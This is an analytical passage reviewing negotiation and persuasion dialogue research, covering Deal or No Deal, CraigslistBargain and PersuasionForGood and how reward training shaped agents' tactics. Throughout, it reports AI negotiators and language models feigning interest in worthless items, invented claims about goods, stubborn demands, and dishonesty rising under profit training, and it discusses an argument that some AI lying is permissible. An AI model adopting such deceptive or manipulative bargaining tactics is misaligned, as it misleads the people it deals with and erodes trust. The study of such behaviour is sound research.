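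The closest available estimate of how often people use this tactic is the 28% from O'Connor and Carnevale's laboratory study. At that rate, about 1,600 of the 5,808 conversations would contain it, and copying would easily explain the model's behavior. But the comparison is loose, because in many of the Facebook scenarios both workers put some value on every item and so had no worthless item to feign interest in. Workers paid 15 cents a conversation also had little reason to scheme.

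A program could use the recorded values to find likely cases of feigned interest, but people would have to read them. A line such as "i love basketball and reading" expresses interest without requesting anything, and some requests for worthless items are careless.

Counting how often each of the four agents asked for worthless items could also separate the effects of reward training from those of rollouts. If the count jumped only in the two agents that use rollouts, that would suggest the cause was the choice among candidate replies, not the reward training. If the imitation agent asked for worthless items more often than the workers did, clumsiness would be the better explanation. Lewis and colleagues released the transcripts and code, so the comparison is still possible.

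## Agreeable human data and negotiators that would not compromise

The 2017 negotiators that were trained to maximise their points often refused to compromise until people gave up on them. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traced this to how readily the workers agreed to deals. About 80% of the workers' conversations end in a deal, so a model trained to imitate them tends to accept whatever it is offered. An agent that practises against this model scores best by conceding nothing, and it never faces a partner that would rather take zero points than a bad deal.

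In one sample conversation, the simulated partner gives up everything it values. The two sides are dividing two books, a hat and three balls. For the reward-trained agent, each book is worth 1 point, and the hat and each ball are worth 2. For the partner, the hat is worth 7, each ball is worth 1 and the books are worth nothing. The agent asks for the balls, the hat and a book. The partner offers the balls and one book, which would give each side 7 points. The agent answers "i will take the balls and hat", and the partner replies "deal". The agent scores 8 points, while the partner gets the two books and scores 0, the same as if it had refused.

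The 80% figure can't explain this on its own, because the effect on training depends on whether greedy demands fail more often than modest ones. As an invented example, suppose a partner accepts 80% of all offers, good or bad. Demanding all 10 points then earns 8 on average, while asking for 6 earns only 4.8. If the partner instead accepts the greedy demand 20% of the time and the modest one 90% of the time, the averages are 2 and 5.4, so the modest demand earns more. A small network that connects its words only loosely to its values will behave more like the first partner. Sampling that favours short stock replies such as "deal" also makes it less discriminating.

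Two copies of the standard agent also get stuck when they face each other. In a printed example, one copy values each of two hats at 3 points and the other values each of two balls at 3, so a good split is easy to find. They keep demanding more until the conversation reaches its limit, and both score zero. The last message offers the other side everything except the book, but too late for a deal.

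### Two rewards and three practice partners

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies: a reward that takes the partner's score into account, and a tougher partner to practise against. For the reward, they used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − a · max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) − b · max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's own points and xⱼ is the partner's. The weight a sets the penalty for being behind, and b sets the penalty for being ahead. The selfish reward sets both weights to zero, so only the agent's points count. The fair reward sets both to 0.75, so each point of difference, in either direction, lowers the agent's reward by 0.75. In the conversation above, the 8–0 deal is worth 8 under the selfish reward but only 2 under the fair one. The 7–7 deal that the partner proposed is worth 7 under both.

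The researchers trained an agent with each reward against each of three partners: the imitation model, a selfish agent and a fair agent. This produced six agents. The selfish agent trained against the imitation model repeats the standard 2017 procedure. All six began as copies of the imitation model and went through nearly 16,000 practice conversations. Any conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and scored zero for both sides, so an agent could now lose points if its partner was stubborn.

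Each agent then negotiated with 90 to 103 people on Prolific, another site for paid online tasks. The researchers had switched to Prolific after getting poor-quality work on Mechanical Turk. Each person took part once, for $2 and a chance at one of fifteen $10 prizes, with better odds for those who did well. People could walk away after a single turn.

| Reward | Practice partner | No deal | Agent's score vs person's, all conversations | Agent's score vs person's, deals only |
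|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model (standard) | 19.8% | 5.6 vs 4.7 | 7.0 vs 5.9 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.2 vs 4.6 | 6.9 vs 6.1 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.9 vs 6.2 | 6.5 vs 6.9 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.2% | 6.0 vs 5.7 | 6.3 vs 6.0 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.0 vs 5.9 | 6.4 vs 6.2 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.8 vs 5.6 | 6.1 vs 5.9 |

The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly. The standard agent made up much of what it lost in failed negotiations through its successful deals. Its stubbornness mostly hurt the people it negotiated with, who averaged 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for people who negotiated with the selfish agent trained against another selfish agent.

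These failure rates aren't comparable with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of conversations the two sides entered different divisions, usually by mistake. Lewis and colleagues scored these conversations as zero, while Chawla and colleagues worked out the intended deal by hand where they could.

### Why a selfish practice partner helped both sides

When the selfish agent trained against another selfish agent, it still earned reward only for its own points. But its partner didn't give in, and if the agent kept repeating a demand, the negotiation reached the 20-message limit and it scored zero. Chawla and colleagues think it learned to make concessions because that was the only way to score. The agent loses the fewest points by giving up items it values little, which the other side often values more.

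In one conversation, a person and the agent had to divide a book, three hats and a ball. The book was worth 10 points to the person, and the other items were worth nothing. The agent valued the ball at 5 points, the book at 2 and each hat at 1. It first asked for the ball and the book. When the person objected, it proposed taking the ball and two hats instead. The agent scored 7 and the person scored 10.

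Training the selfish agent against a fair one had the opposite effect. Fair agents are easy to exploit, so the selfish agent met even less resistance than in standard training, and almost a quarter of its conversations with people failed.

There is fairly good evidence that people got more from the selfish agent with the selfish partner, since even in completed deals they scored a point more than with the standard agent. Chawla and colleagues also say it finds creative deals that raise the combined score, but the evidence for that is weaker. The combined score in completed deals was 13.4, against 12.8 for the standard agent, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4. People were also more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better, though this selfish agent came close.

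A model can therefore learn to be stubborn in the standard training even if the people it learns from were not stubborn. Removing hard bargainers from the transcripts would make this worse.

### Asking for worthless items again

Chawla and colleagues didn't count feigned interest, but one of the conversations they printed looks like a clear case. It involves the agent whose partners did so well. The agent and a person were dividing a book, four hats and two balls. The book was worth nothing to the agent, each hat 2 points and each ball 1. The person offered all the hats, and the agent replied "i need the hats and the book". The person repeated the offer, the agent refused, and the person added a ball. The agent then accepted the hats and the ball without the book, scoring 9 to the person's 7. The agent had learned to compromise, but it evidently still bargained with an item worth nothing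 to it.

Another request looks more like a blunder. The standard agent, for which balls were worth nothing and hats were worth 2 points each, first asked for "the hats and books" and then for "the balls and books". The person, who wanted the balls but not the hats, walked away without a deal.

The fair reward can encourage an agent to keep items that are worthless to it. One fair agent asked for a ball worth 7 points to it and two books worth nothing to it, and got them. The person took the hats, worth 6 points to them. The agent's reward was 7 − 0.75 × 1 = 6.25. If it had given the person the books, the person would have had 10 points, 3 more than the agent, and the agent's reward would have fallen to 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75.

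### Large language models in the same game

Large language models can play this game from a written statement of the rules, because they have already learned to converse from vast amounts of general text. *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, a short hackathon report by Elias, Liu and Wang from October 2023, describes experiments with systems such as GPT-4 in which language models feigned interest in worthless items without any prompt to deceive. They give an example but don't report how often this happened, and they call the evidence weak. Telling the agent that moved first that it could misrepresent its values raised its normalised reward from 0.65 to 0.71. The same instruction raised the reward of the agent that moved second only from 0.45 to 0.48.

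Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models and varied the prompts more systematically. One prompt gave only the rules of the game. The others added an instruction to lie, an instruction to be honest, or "MAXIMIZE YOUR UTILITY AT ALL COSTS!" A language model estimated what the listener believed about the speaker's values before and after the conversation. The score measures how far those beliefs moved from the truth, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of messages were lies.

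Given only the rules, the models' deception scores ranged from 0.11 for a Mistral model to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. Telling the models to maximise utility raised the score in seven of the eight, although the paper's text says it reduced deception in this game. Telling them to be honest raised the score in all seven models with a reported result. The increase under the honesty instruction is a reason for caution about the measure, since confused talk or a listener's bad guess can also produce false beliefs.

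The same results allow a rough comparison between imitating text and later training. The base versions of two Llama models, trained only to predict text, scored 0.33 and 0.31, while the versions further trained to follow instructions scored 0.16 and 0.31. The further training didn't reward points in this game, but whatever misled the listeners was already present in the base models. These models also agreed on a division in 99.8% of conversations, so using them as practice partners for a new negotiator could lead to the same problem as in 2017.

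Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained a language model to score points in this game. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each round, with no human conversations as examples. The researchers kept the conversations that scored above average, trained the model on them and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Against Mechanical Turk workers, the model's agreement rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5% and its average score from 0.8 to 4.9.

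Here, training the model to score points made it more agreeable, probably because its initial partner hardly ever reached a deal. Copies of the untrained model agreed with each other in only 6.8% of games and averaged 0.4 points, so almost any deal scored above average. With people, nearly all the improvement came from reaching more deals, and scores among completed deals didn't rise with training.

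Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 check the messages and proposals from the model's self-play games for inconsistencies. The share with an inconsistency fell from 27% to 6%, and they suggest that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict. But their count can't show how much lying declined, because it combines lies about an item's value with impossible proposals and proposals that contradict what the players had agreed. It would also usually miss feigned interest, since a player can ask for a worthless book without stating what it is worth.

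They also trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the workers' 2017 conversations that had earned points. It then averaged 4.8 against people, about the same as the model that had practised for ten rounds without those conversations. Adding two rounds of practice raised the score to 5.7.

Newer models misstate facts in such games less often, at least by the definitions in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude, in seven negotiation games, among them Deal or No Deal and the campsite game from *CaSiNo*. When the models negotiated from written instructions, 2.6% of runs contained a false statement about the negotiation, invented urgency or a promise outside the game's terms. The rate was 5.5% when a simulated user took part and the model could consult them. This behaviour was almost uncorrelated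 with the payout.

These rates pool all seven games, and none of the categories covers feigned interest. Presenting a user's flexible preference as a fixed demand is a related tactic, which Pan and colleagues counted separately because it can be legitimate. It appeared in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one.

Reward training did make models less honest when they haggled over a price, a task similar to the game. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models without telling them to mislead. On a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, models that knew both sides' price limits while their partner did not scored between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". Their misleading statements didn't get them better deals, as the side that knew less usually got the better price. Further training on profit produced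 better deals and more dishonesty. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models in price negotiations also invented better offers from elsewhere.

### Using the tactic without training on these conversations

The models in the hackathon experiment had no extra training on the 2017 conversations and no reward for points in this game. If they did feign interest, a model can use the tactic without either.

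The models may still have copied the tactic. The conversations have been public since 2017, and papers such as *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) print excerpts from them. The original paper and the news coverage explain the tactic in plain English. Even a model that had seen none of this would have been trained on descriptions of haggling in novels, sales advice and negotiation textbooks. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that sales pitches and exaggerated claims in the training text may be one cause of deception. They also suggest that a model may infer from its goal and the hidden values that misleading its partner would help.

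The rules make that inference easy because an item worth nothing to one player is always worth something to the other. A model trained on text about bargaining chips could apply the idea here even if its training data included no conversations about books, hats and balls.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by changing the rules and telling a model that its partner also places no value on the items the model finds worthless. A model that reasons from the rules should then stop asking for those items, while one repeating a familiar pattern might continue. Pan and colleagues had their models write private reasoning before each action, which could also help distinguish a planned trade from a mistake, though it may not reveal everything that influenced the choice. To find out what reward adds, researchers could count requests for worthless items in each of Liao and colleagues'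 ten rounds, starting with the untrained model.

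## CraigslistBargain: haggling over prices, and separating tactics from wording

Players who divide books, hats and balls can mislead each other about little except what they want, but someone selling a used car can also mislead the buyer about the car. In 2018 He He and three colleagues at Stanford University published CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 conversations in which pairs of Mechanical Turk workers haggled over items from real advertisements. Their paper, *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, also presents a way to reward a model for its tactics while it still uses the workers' sentences.

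### Selling things that neither worker had seen

The researchers took 1,402 adverts for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from the San Francisco pages of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. In each conversation, one worker played the seller and another the buyer. Both saw the advert and the asking price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. They took turns writing until one accepted a price the other had entered, or one of them quit. Conversations averaged about 140 words, nearly three times as long as those in Deal or No Deal.

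The researchers encouraged workers to embellish the item and to bargain over extras such as free delivery. Zhou, He and colleagues (2019) ran the same task for *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* and told workers to negotiate hard. The 2018 paper gives no figure for pay or bonuses, so it's unclear whether a worker lost anything by missing the target.

In one printed conversation, the seller asks $275 for a ten-year-old television and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer asks about scratches, and the seller replies that the set "works like a champ" and has no scratches or problems. The buyer offers $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery, and they settle on $225 with delivery included. The advert said that the television looked like new, but the worker playing the seller had never seen it, and no delivery would take place.

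The table shows other tactics from the conversations, with the records that could show a statement to be false. The budget example comes from *RESPER* (2021), for which Dutt, Sinha and colleagues labelled 800 of the conversations by hand.

| Tactic | What a worker wrote | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the goods | "I just installed a new lamp in it" | The advert |
| Cheap talk (remarks that commit the speaker to nothing) | "its for my daughter for her job, she delivers lemonade" | Nothing |
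| Side offer | "Throw in a couple of movies" | Nothing |
| Appeal to sympathy | "she is very sick" (of the buyer's mother) | Nothing |
| Plea of a small budget | "I only have $130 in my budget this month" | The buyer's target, loosely |

The workers were playing roles, so most of these statements aren't true or false in the ordinary way. Even a buyer's plea about their budget is hard to judge, because a target price isn't a spending limit. Sellers had no private lowest price, so a seller who refused to go lower wasn't hiding one. The Stanford researchers don't report checking any claims, even against the adverts.

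Dutt and colleagues labelled 4.66% of buyers' messages and 0.34% of sellers' as appeals to pity. At about twelve messages a conversation, that is roughly 220 appeals by buyers, or one for every three or four conversations. The appeals had no clear link with the final price. Buyers who flatly rejected a price tended to pay less, and those who stalled or asked tentatively for a discount tended to pay more.

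Zhou and colleagues used the conversations to coach human sellers. Before each message, one model predicted which tactics a worker might use next, and another selected those associated with high prices in earlier conversations. The program then showed the seller examples of these tactics. One suggestion was to talk about personal experience with the product, which a worker who had never used it would have to make up. The coaching raised sellers' profits by 59%, but it also recommended plain moves such as naming a price, so invented experience can't explain the whole increase.

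### One model for the tactic, workers' sentences for the wording

A model that writes word by word learns tactics and wording together. Rewarding it for good deals changes both, and the language often falls apart. The Stanford researchers divided the work into three steps:

1. A parser turns the latest message into a coarse act, a short code such as propose(150). It uses keyword rules. The first price in a conversation counts as "propose", a new price as "counter" and a reply to a question as "inform", whatever the reply says.
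2. A manager, a small neural network, looks at the acts so far and picks the next one. It doesn't read the sentences. It works with prices on a scale where 1 is its own target and 0 is the worst price it should take.
3. A generator searches the workers' messages, with the prices blanked out, for ones that performed the chosen act in a similar context. It picks one of the best matches and fills in the new price.

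Reward training changes only the manager. The parser records the buyer's $150 offer for the television as propose(150), and the worker playing the seller answered with counter(245). A manager that splits the difference between $150 and $275 would choose counter(212), and the template "How about [price]?" could express either counteroffer. A manager that never lowers its price would insist on $275, and the generator would retrieve a sentence that some worker had used to insist.

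Tactics and wording aren't completely separated. The worker who asked for $245 also offered free delivery, but the parser recorded only the price. If the generator reuses a sentence like that, the program offers a delivery that the manager never chose. It can also repeat workers' embellishments and mentions of sick relatives. In one printed chat, a program playing the buyer of a Fitbit activity tracker tells the seller "yes, i really need one".

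This makes it easier to trace where some tactics come from. When the program makes false statements about itself or the goods, it is using sentences that workers wrote, though these may have been harmless in their original setting. Reward training can make such sentences more frequent by favouring the dialogue acts they express, but it can't create new ones. It can still teach the program new ways of using prices, such as holding out longer than workers did.

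### What the rewards did to the bargaining

The researchers compared imitation managers, a version with hand-written price rules, and managers trained for three different rewards. They also trained ordinary word-by-word models for comparison. The utility reward depends on the final price. With L as the asking price, T as the buyer's target and M as the midpoint between them, a buyer who pays p scores

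U = (M − p) / (M − T)

and the seller scores the same amount with the opposite sign. For the television, M is $233.50, so the deal at $225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller −0.2. The fairness reward favours prices near the midpoint, and the length reward counts messages. Under all three, a conversation without a deal scores −1.

Each reward-trained model learned from 5,000 conversations with a fixed imitation model. Mechanical Turk workers then each chatted with one of the nine systems or with another worker, and rated from 1 to 5 how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

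| Partner | Human-likeness | Utility | Fairness | Agreed | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another worker | 4.3 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 75% | 7.8 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Imitation, acts with price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
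| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | −0.62 | −1.24 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 68% | 7.1 |
| Length reward, words | 1.9 | −0.79 | −1.58 | 85% | 13.8 |
| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 0.89 | −1.78 | 40% | 11.8 |

Splitting tactics from wording kept the language readable. The word-by-word model trained for utility almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. Three sentences made up 82% of what it wrote, and three sentences made up everything written by the word-by-word models trained for fairness and length.

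The managers that worked with acts developed different styles. The one trained for utility held firm on its price, which frustrated people. The one trained for fairness aimed for the midpoint, and as a seller it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first because it didn't have access to the buyer's target. The one trained for length delayed submitting offers and asked more questions. As a buyer, it phrased 42% of its messages as questions, compared with 30% for the other models. When it asked a worker how old a Fitbit was, the worker replied, "I've only had it for about a few months". The paper prints only half of the advert, and that half doesn't mention this detail.

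The researchers conclude that these managers optimised their rewards. With people as partners, the results are less flattering. The manager trained for length had shorter conversations than the imitation manager, and the one trained for fairness struck less even deals on average. (In every row, the fairness score is twice the average utility with a minus sign, so generous and greedy deals can cancel out.)

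The manager trained for utility got excellent prices, but only in the 22% of conversations that ended in a deal. The utility column appears to cover only completed deals. If so, counting each failure as −1 gives an average reward of 0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78, or −0.56. The same calculation gives −0.11 for the imitation manager and −0.08 for the manager with price rules, which set counter-offers by splitting the difference. The researchers blame a practice partner that gave in too easily, as in Deal or No Deal. The manager still learned to be stubborn, even though the reward was applied to acts instead of words.

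### Whether a price bluff is wrong

Some of what these models copied may be harmless. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that a false statement in a negotiation is unethical only if it breaks trust that the speaker invited. It cites the feigned interest shown by agents in Deal or No Deal as something agents can learn from human negotiators, although the passage it quotes from Lewis and colleagues attributes this behavior to the agents' pursuit of their goals.

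Its main example is a car dealer who says that nobody in the area sells a certain car for less than $25,000, then offers it for $24,500. The customer pretends to have a budget of $20,000. Both are lying, but each treats the other's figure as an opening move, so neither is deceived. If the same dealer falsely says that mechanics recently certified the airbags, the lie is wrong because the customer has good reason to believe it.

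The paper also argues against strict honesty. In its example, a dealer truthfully names $32,000 as the lowest possible price, but the customer thinks this is a bluff, offers $26,000 and leaves annoyed. A chatbot that never lies could lose deals in the same way, leaving both sides worse off. This argument assumes that the dealer has no convincing way to signal honesty. Shops with fixed prices have solved that problem, and a company could tell customers that its chatbot's prices are final.

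The trust test would allow many pleas about budgets and lowest prices in CraigslistBargain, but not a false claim that a television has no faults. The story about the sick mother is harder to judge because it isn't about price and works only if the seller believes it. A model that copies the workers therefore learns acceptable and unacceptable lies together. The parser can't separate them, because it can label both a claim about budget ("I can't pay more than $60") and a claim about condition ("the brakes are new") as "inform" when they answer a question.

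The workers were also freer to invent details than a real seller is. Each knew that the other had never owned the item, so neither had reason to trust anything said about it. By the paper's own test, even an invented claim about a car's brakes was acceptable between them. The same claim is not acceptable when a model trained on their conversations repeats it to someone buying a real car.

The argument also assumes that listeners know how much to discount what they are told. People may trust a chatbot about everything, including price, and the paper leaves that question to surveys. Tests between language models offer a rough comparison. Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored how readily each model believed its partner from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. When neither side knew the other's price limit, as in ordinary haggling, the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 1.4 and 1.9, which is slightly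 sceptical. When the partner knew both limits, the less informed model scored between 2.2 and 2.7, which is slightly trusting.

Training for profit could also do harm in those tests. Under one of two training methods, sellers pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money. In another version, one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. Its messages stayed bland and pleasant while its offers moved past the other side's limit. A filter that checked only for lies in the wording would miss much of this harm.

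The paper suggests that Scandinavians expect more candour about prices than Americans do, so a bluff that is acceptable in the United States could be a breach of trust in Scandinavia. It bases this on a general account of cultural norms, not on measurements. Still, adverts from one part of California are a narrow basis for training a model that will bargain elsewhere.

### How experience changes people's readiness to deceive

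Even within one country, people's willingness to deceive isn't fixed. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked American workers on Mechanical Turk which of 17 tactics they would authorise in a negotiation, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("certainly"). A deception score combined ten of the tactics, which involved misrepresenting facts or goals, withholding information, or strategically displaying emotions such as anger.

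In the first study, 741 people rated the acceptability of withholding information at 5.1 on average, compared with 3.7 for misrepresentation. Those who considered themselves experienced negotiators accepted deception slightly more, with a correlation of 0.16. People also accepted it more when they imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them (4.17) than when they imagined negotiating themselves (3.86). In a second study, with 173 people, the correlation between experience and acceptance of deception was 0.31. Among people with similar experience, those whose negotiations had been less pleasant accepted more deception.

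These correlations can't show that bargaining changes anyone, so in the third study 190 people negotiated with a computer agent for ten minutes. Some agents opened with greedy demands and conceded slowly, while others made fair offers throughout. Within each group, some were polite and some were rude. No agent lied or withheld information. The participants answered the deception questions before and after the negotiation.

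| Agent | Deception score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 |

The change in willingness to deceive differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.02), and rudeness had no reliable effect. Willingness fell significantly after a fair agent (p = 0.03), but its rise after a tough agent wasn't significant (p = 0.16). The safer reading is therefore that a fair partner made people less willing to deceive, although Mell and colleagues emphasise that tough agents made people more willing. The changes were also small, and they concerned what people would authorise, not what they went on to do.

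The result still matters for anyone who treats transcripts as a record of how people bargain. A worker who has just met a stubborn partner may approach the next conversation differently, and researchers who encourage embellishment will probably get more of it. The share of buyers who pleaded poverty in CraigslistBargain therefore depends on the task, its instructions and the partners involved. It isn't a fixed human rate of manipulation, and it may differ when people bargain with a machine.

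### Rewarding the wording as well

Researchers still use CraigslistBargain to train and test bargaining models, and they mostly judge success by price. *DialogXpert* (2025) uses a language model to propose several possible acts at each turn, and measures success by how close the final price comes to the buyer's target.

In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the split between tactic and wording but rewarded both. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to play the buyer. It first imitated an equal mix of human conversations and ones generated with GPT-5.5, then practised against a simulated seller run by a DeepSeek model. At selected points, the training program tried two tactics, each with two wordings, and played out all four versions to the end.

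This lets the program divide the credit for a message in two:

Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

V is the expected score before the model chooses a tactic, U is the expected score after it chooses the tactic, and Q is the expected score after it also chooses the sentence. Suppose V is 0.45, U is 0.50 when the tactic is giving information, and Q is 0.60 for one particular sentence. The tactic adds 0.05 to the expected score and the sentence adds another 0.10. If that sentence is an invented story about a sick mother, training makes the model more likely to tell it. The 2018 system couldn't learn this way, because its generator was never trained for reward.

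Reward training raised the average score from 0.440 to 0.491, on a scale where 0 is the seller's target price or no deal and 1 is the buyer's target price. The best method using GPT-5.5 scored 0.489. The share of conversations ending in a deal barely changed, from 55% to 57%. The model proposed prices and gave information more often, and made less small talk. Human judges found it more persuasive than GPT-5.5 with ordinary instructions, but less natural.

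Ma and colleagues didn't measure honesty. "Giving information" includes describing the buyer's own constraints, so its rise could reflect useful facts, invented excuses or both. The data includes the adverts and target prices, so researchers could count the statements that contradict them before and after reward training. They would have to treat personal stories separately, because the records contain nothing to check them against.

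Newer bargaining data can make deception an explicit part of the task. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) presents scenarios in several kinds of market, most of which allow agents to misrepresent the product or their bargaining position. The paper lists this as an ethical risk.

Real sellers already use such systems. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargaining agent that thousands of people tested on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, and reports that it helped them close more deals. The goods there are real, so a buyer who believes an embellishment overpays.

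## PersuasionForGood: asking strangers to donate

In PersuasionForGood, one Mechanical Turk worker urged another to donate part of their real pay to Save the Children, an international charity. A worker who believed an exaggeration could therefore lose money, unlike a buyer in CraigslistBargain, where the goods were imaginary. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi et al., 2019) presented the 1,017 conversations as groundwork for a chatbot that would persuade people to do good and adapt its approach to each person's character.

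### The task

Over two months, 1,285 workers took part. They first answered 62 questions about their personality, morals, values and way of making decisions. The software then randomly made one worker in each pair the persuader and the other the persuadee, who knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, each worker privately chose how much, if anything, to donate, up to the full payment for the task. The conversations average roughly 400 words, eight times as many as in Deal or No Deal.

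The task page gave persuaders tips on different strategies, with example sentences, so some of the tactics in the transcripts came from the researchers. A worker who wrote "I will match your donation" may have thought of it alone or adapted it from the page. Wang and colleagues report no comparison group without the tips, so the transcripts show which tactics workers were willing to use but not which ones they would have come up with themselves.

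Other material plainly came from the workers themselves. In one conversation, the persuader begins by describing a different charity, for children in West Africa. The persuadee objects that the task is about Save the Children. The persuader switches to that charity, says it works in 12 countries (it works in more than 100) and knows of no big company that supports it. The persuadee replies that IKEA and Disney do, and agrees to donate anyway.

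### Ten strategies

Four research assistants drew up labels from persuasion theories and ten sample conversations, then labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 conversations. Of 4,313 sentences, 2,576 used one of ten strategies. The rest included greetings, thanks and requests for a donation.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or an outside source | "the charity is highly rated" | 779 |
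| Donation information | Explains how donating works | "The research team will collect all donations" | 362 |
| Logical appeal | Argues from reasons and evidence that a donation will help | "Your donation could … help many young children" | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a moving story, or arouses empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help" | 237 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions or expectations about the donation | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
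| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about relevant personal experience | "Do you have kids?" | 151 |
| Self-modelling | Announces a donation of their own as an example to follow | "I will match your donation" | 150 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Makes a small request to prepare for a larger one | "even a small help is a lot" | 134 |
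| Personal story | Tells of someone who gave or was helped | "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts" | 91 |

The assistants' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.70 on every label, but they measured it on five conversations, which would contain only one or two personal stories. Some labels are also loose. One of the paper's two examples of a logical appeal tells the persuadee to feel proud of their decision, which is closer to flattery.

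Factual claims about the charity and the donation procedure make up 44% of the strategy sentences. Much of the persuasion therefore consisted of giving information, though nobody checked whether the claims were right.

### Where persuasion could become manipulation

An emotion appeal is manipulative when it works mainly by making the listener feel guilty for hesitating, or angry enough to stop thinking. The danger to children in Syria was real and a relevant reason to donate, even if hearing about it was upsetting. Wang and colleagues count guilt and anger together with empathy and storytelling, so their total of 237 emotion appeals doesn't show how many were manipulative.

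The researchers define foot-in-the-door as a strategy that conceals the persuader's real request, but their examples are milder and mostly tell people that small sums help. Even so, a small request can be hard to refuse. In one conversation, a persuadee says they have nothing to give until they have a steady income. The persuader replies, "a penny couldn't hurt could it?", gets the penny, and then promises to give five times as much.

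Readers can't verify a persuader's personal story. One persuader described a family drive to collect supplies for teachers, which may well have happened. Inventing such a story would be a breach of trust because the persuadee, unlike the role-players in CraigslistBargain, had reason to believe it and real money to lose.

The researchers do have evidence of whether people kept their promises to donate. In the conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the persuader says they will have "no moral right to donate less" if the persuadee gives the full 30 cents, and the two agree to give 30 cents each. In a conversation printed in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024), a persuader admitted when questioned that they had not donated yet. Another, asked whether they would donate, replied "I would and I have!"

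No one appears to have published a count of how many persuaders kept such promises. Wang and colleagues report broken promises only for persuadees, though they do report that 42% of all persuaders gave something. The 150 self-modelling sentences come from 300 conversations, and the printed example contains two of them, so it's possible that everyone who promised donated, or that many did not. The researchers recorded both the words and the amounts, which would show how many kept their promises.

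### Who gave, and who only said they would

In all, 545 persuadees (54%) and 424 persuaders donated. Wang and colleagues give the average donation as $0.35. In the labelled conversations, 236 persuadees agreed to donate. Of these, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said and 7 gave more. (The percentages printed beside these counts imply a total of about 205, so the counts are the safer figures.)

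A model that learns only from the dialogue text can't distinguish these broken promises from kept ones. If researchers rewarded a model whenever its partner said yes, it could learn to press people until they agreed, whether or not they then donated. To avoid this, researchers would have to reward it for the amounts people entered privately afterwards.

Those amounts need cleaning first. Workers in the transcripts mention limits of 30 cents and of two dollars, but *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) calculates an average of $4.05 among donors from the public data. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) reports a mean of $39.74 across 300 conversations, with a median of $0.25. Some entries must be wrong, perhaps because people typed 50 when they meant 50 cents. Whether a persuadee gave anything is a more reliable measure, and Petrova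 and colleagues find the same 545 donors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether any of the ten strategies was associated with donating, using data from 252 persuadees. Only donation information had a significant effect (p < 0.05). Its coefficient of 0.31 corresponds to about 36% higher odds of donating for each unit of the strategy. But ten tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive if they are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researchers also point out that people who already intended to donate would be the ones to ask how. Emotion appeals and self-modelling had coefficients close to zero.

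The persuadee's character mattered more. Agreeable people gave more often, as did those who scored high on caring for others. The researchers also looked for strategies that worked on particular kinds of people and found, for instance, that personal questions were associated with more donations from neurotic persuadees. They tested more than a hundred combinations, of which five or six would look significant by chance, and they warn against reading much into the results. A chatbot built on such results would choose its questions based on how neurotic a person is, which is hard to reconcile with giving them true and relevant reasons.

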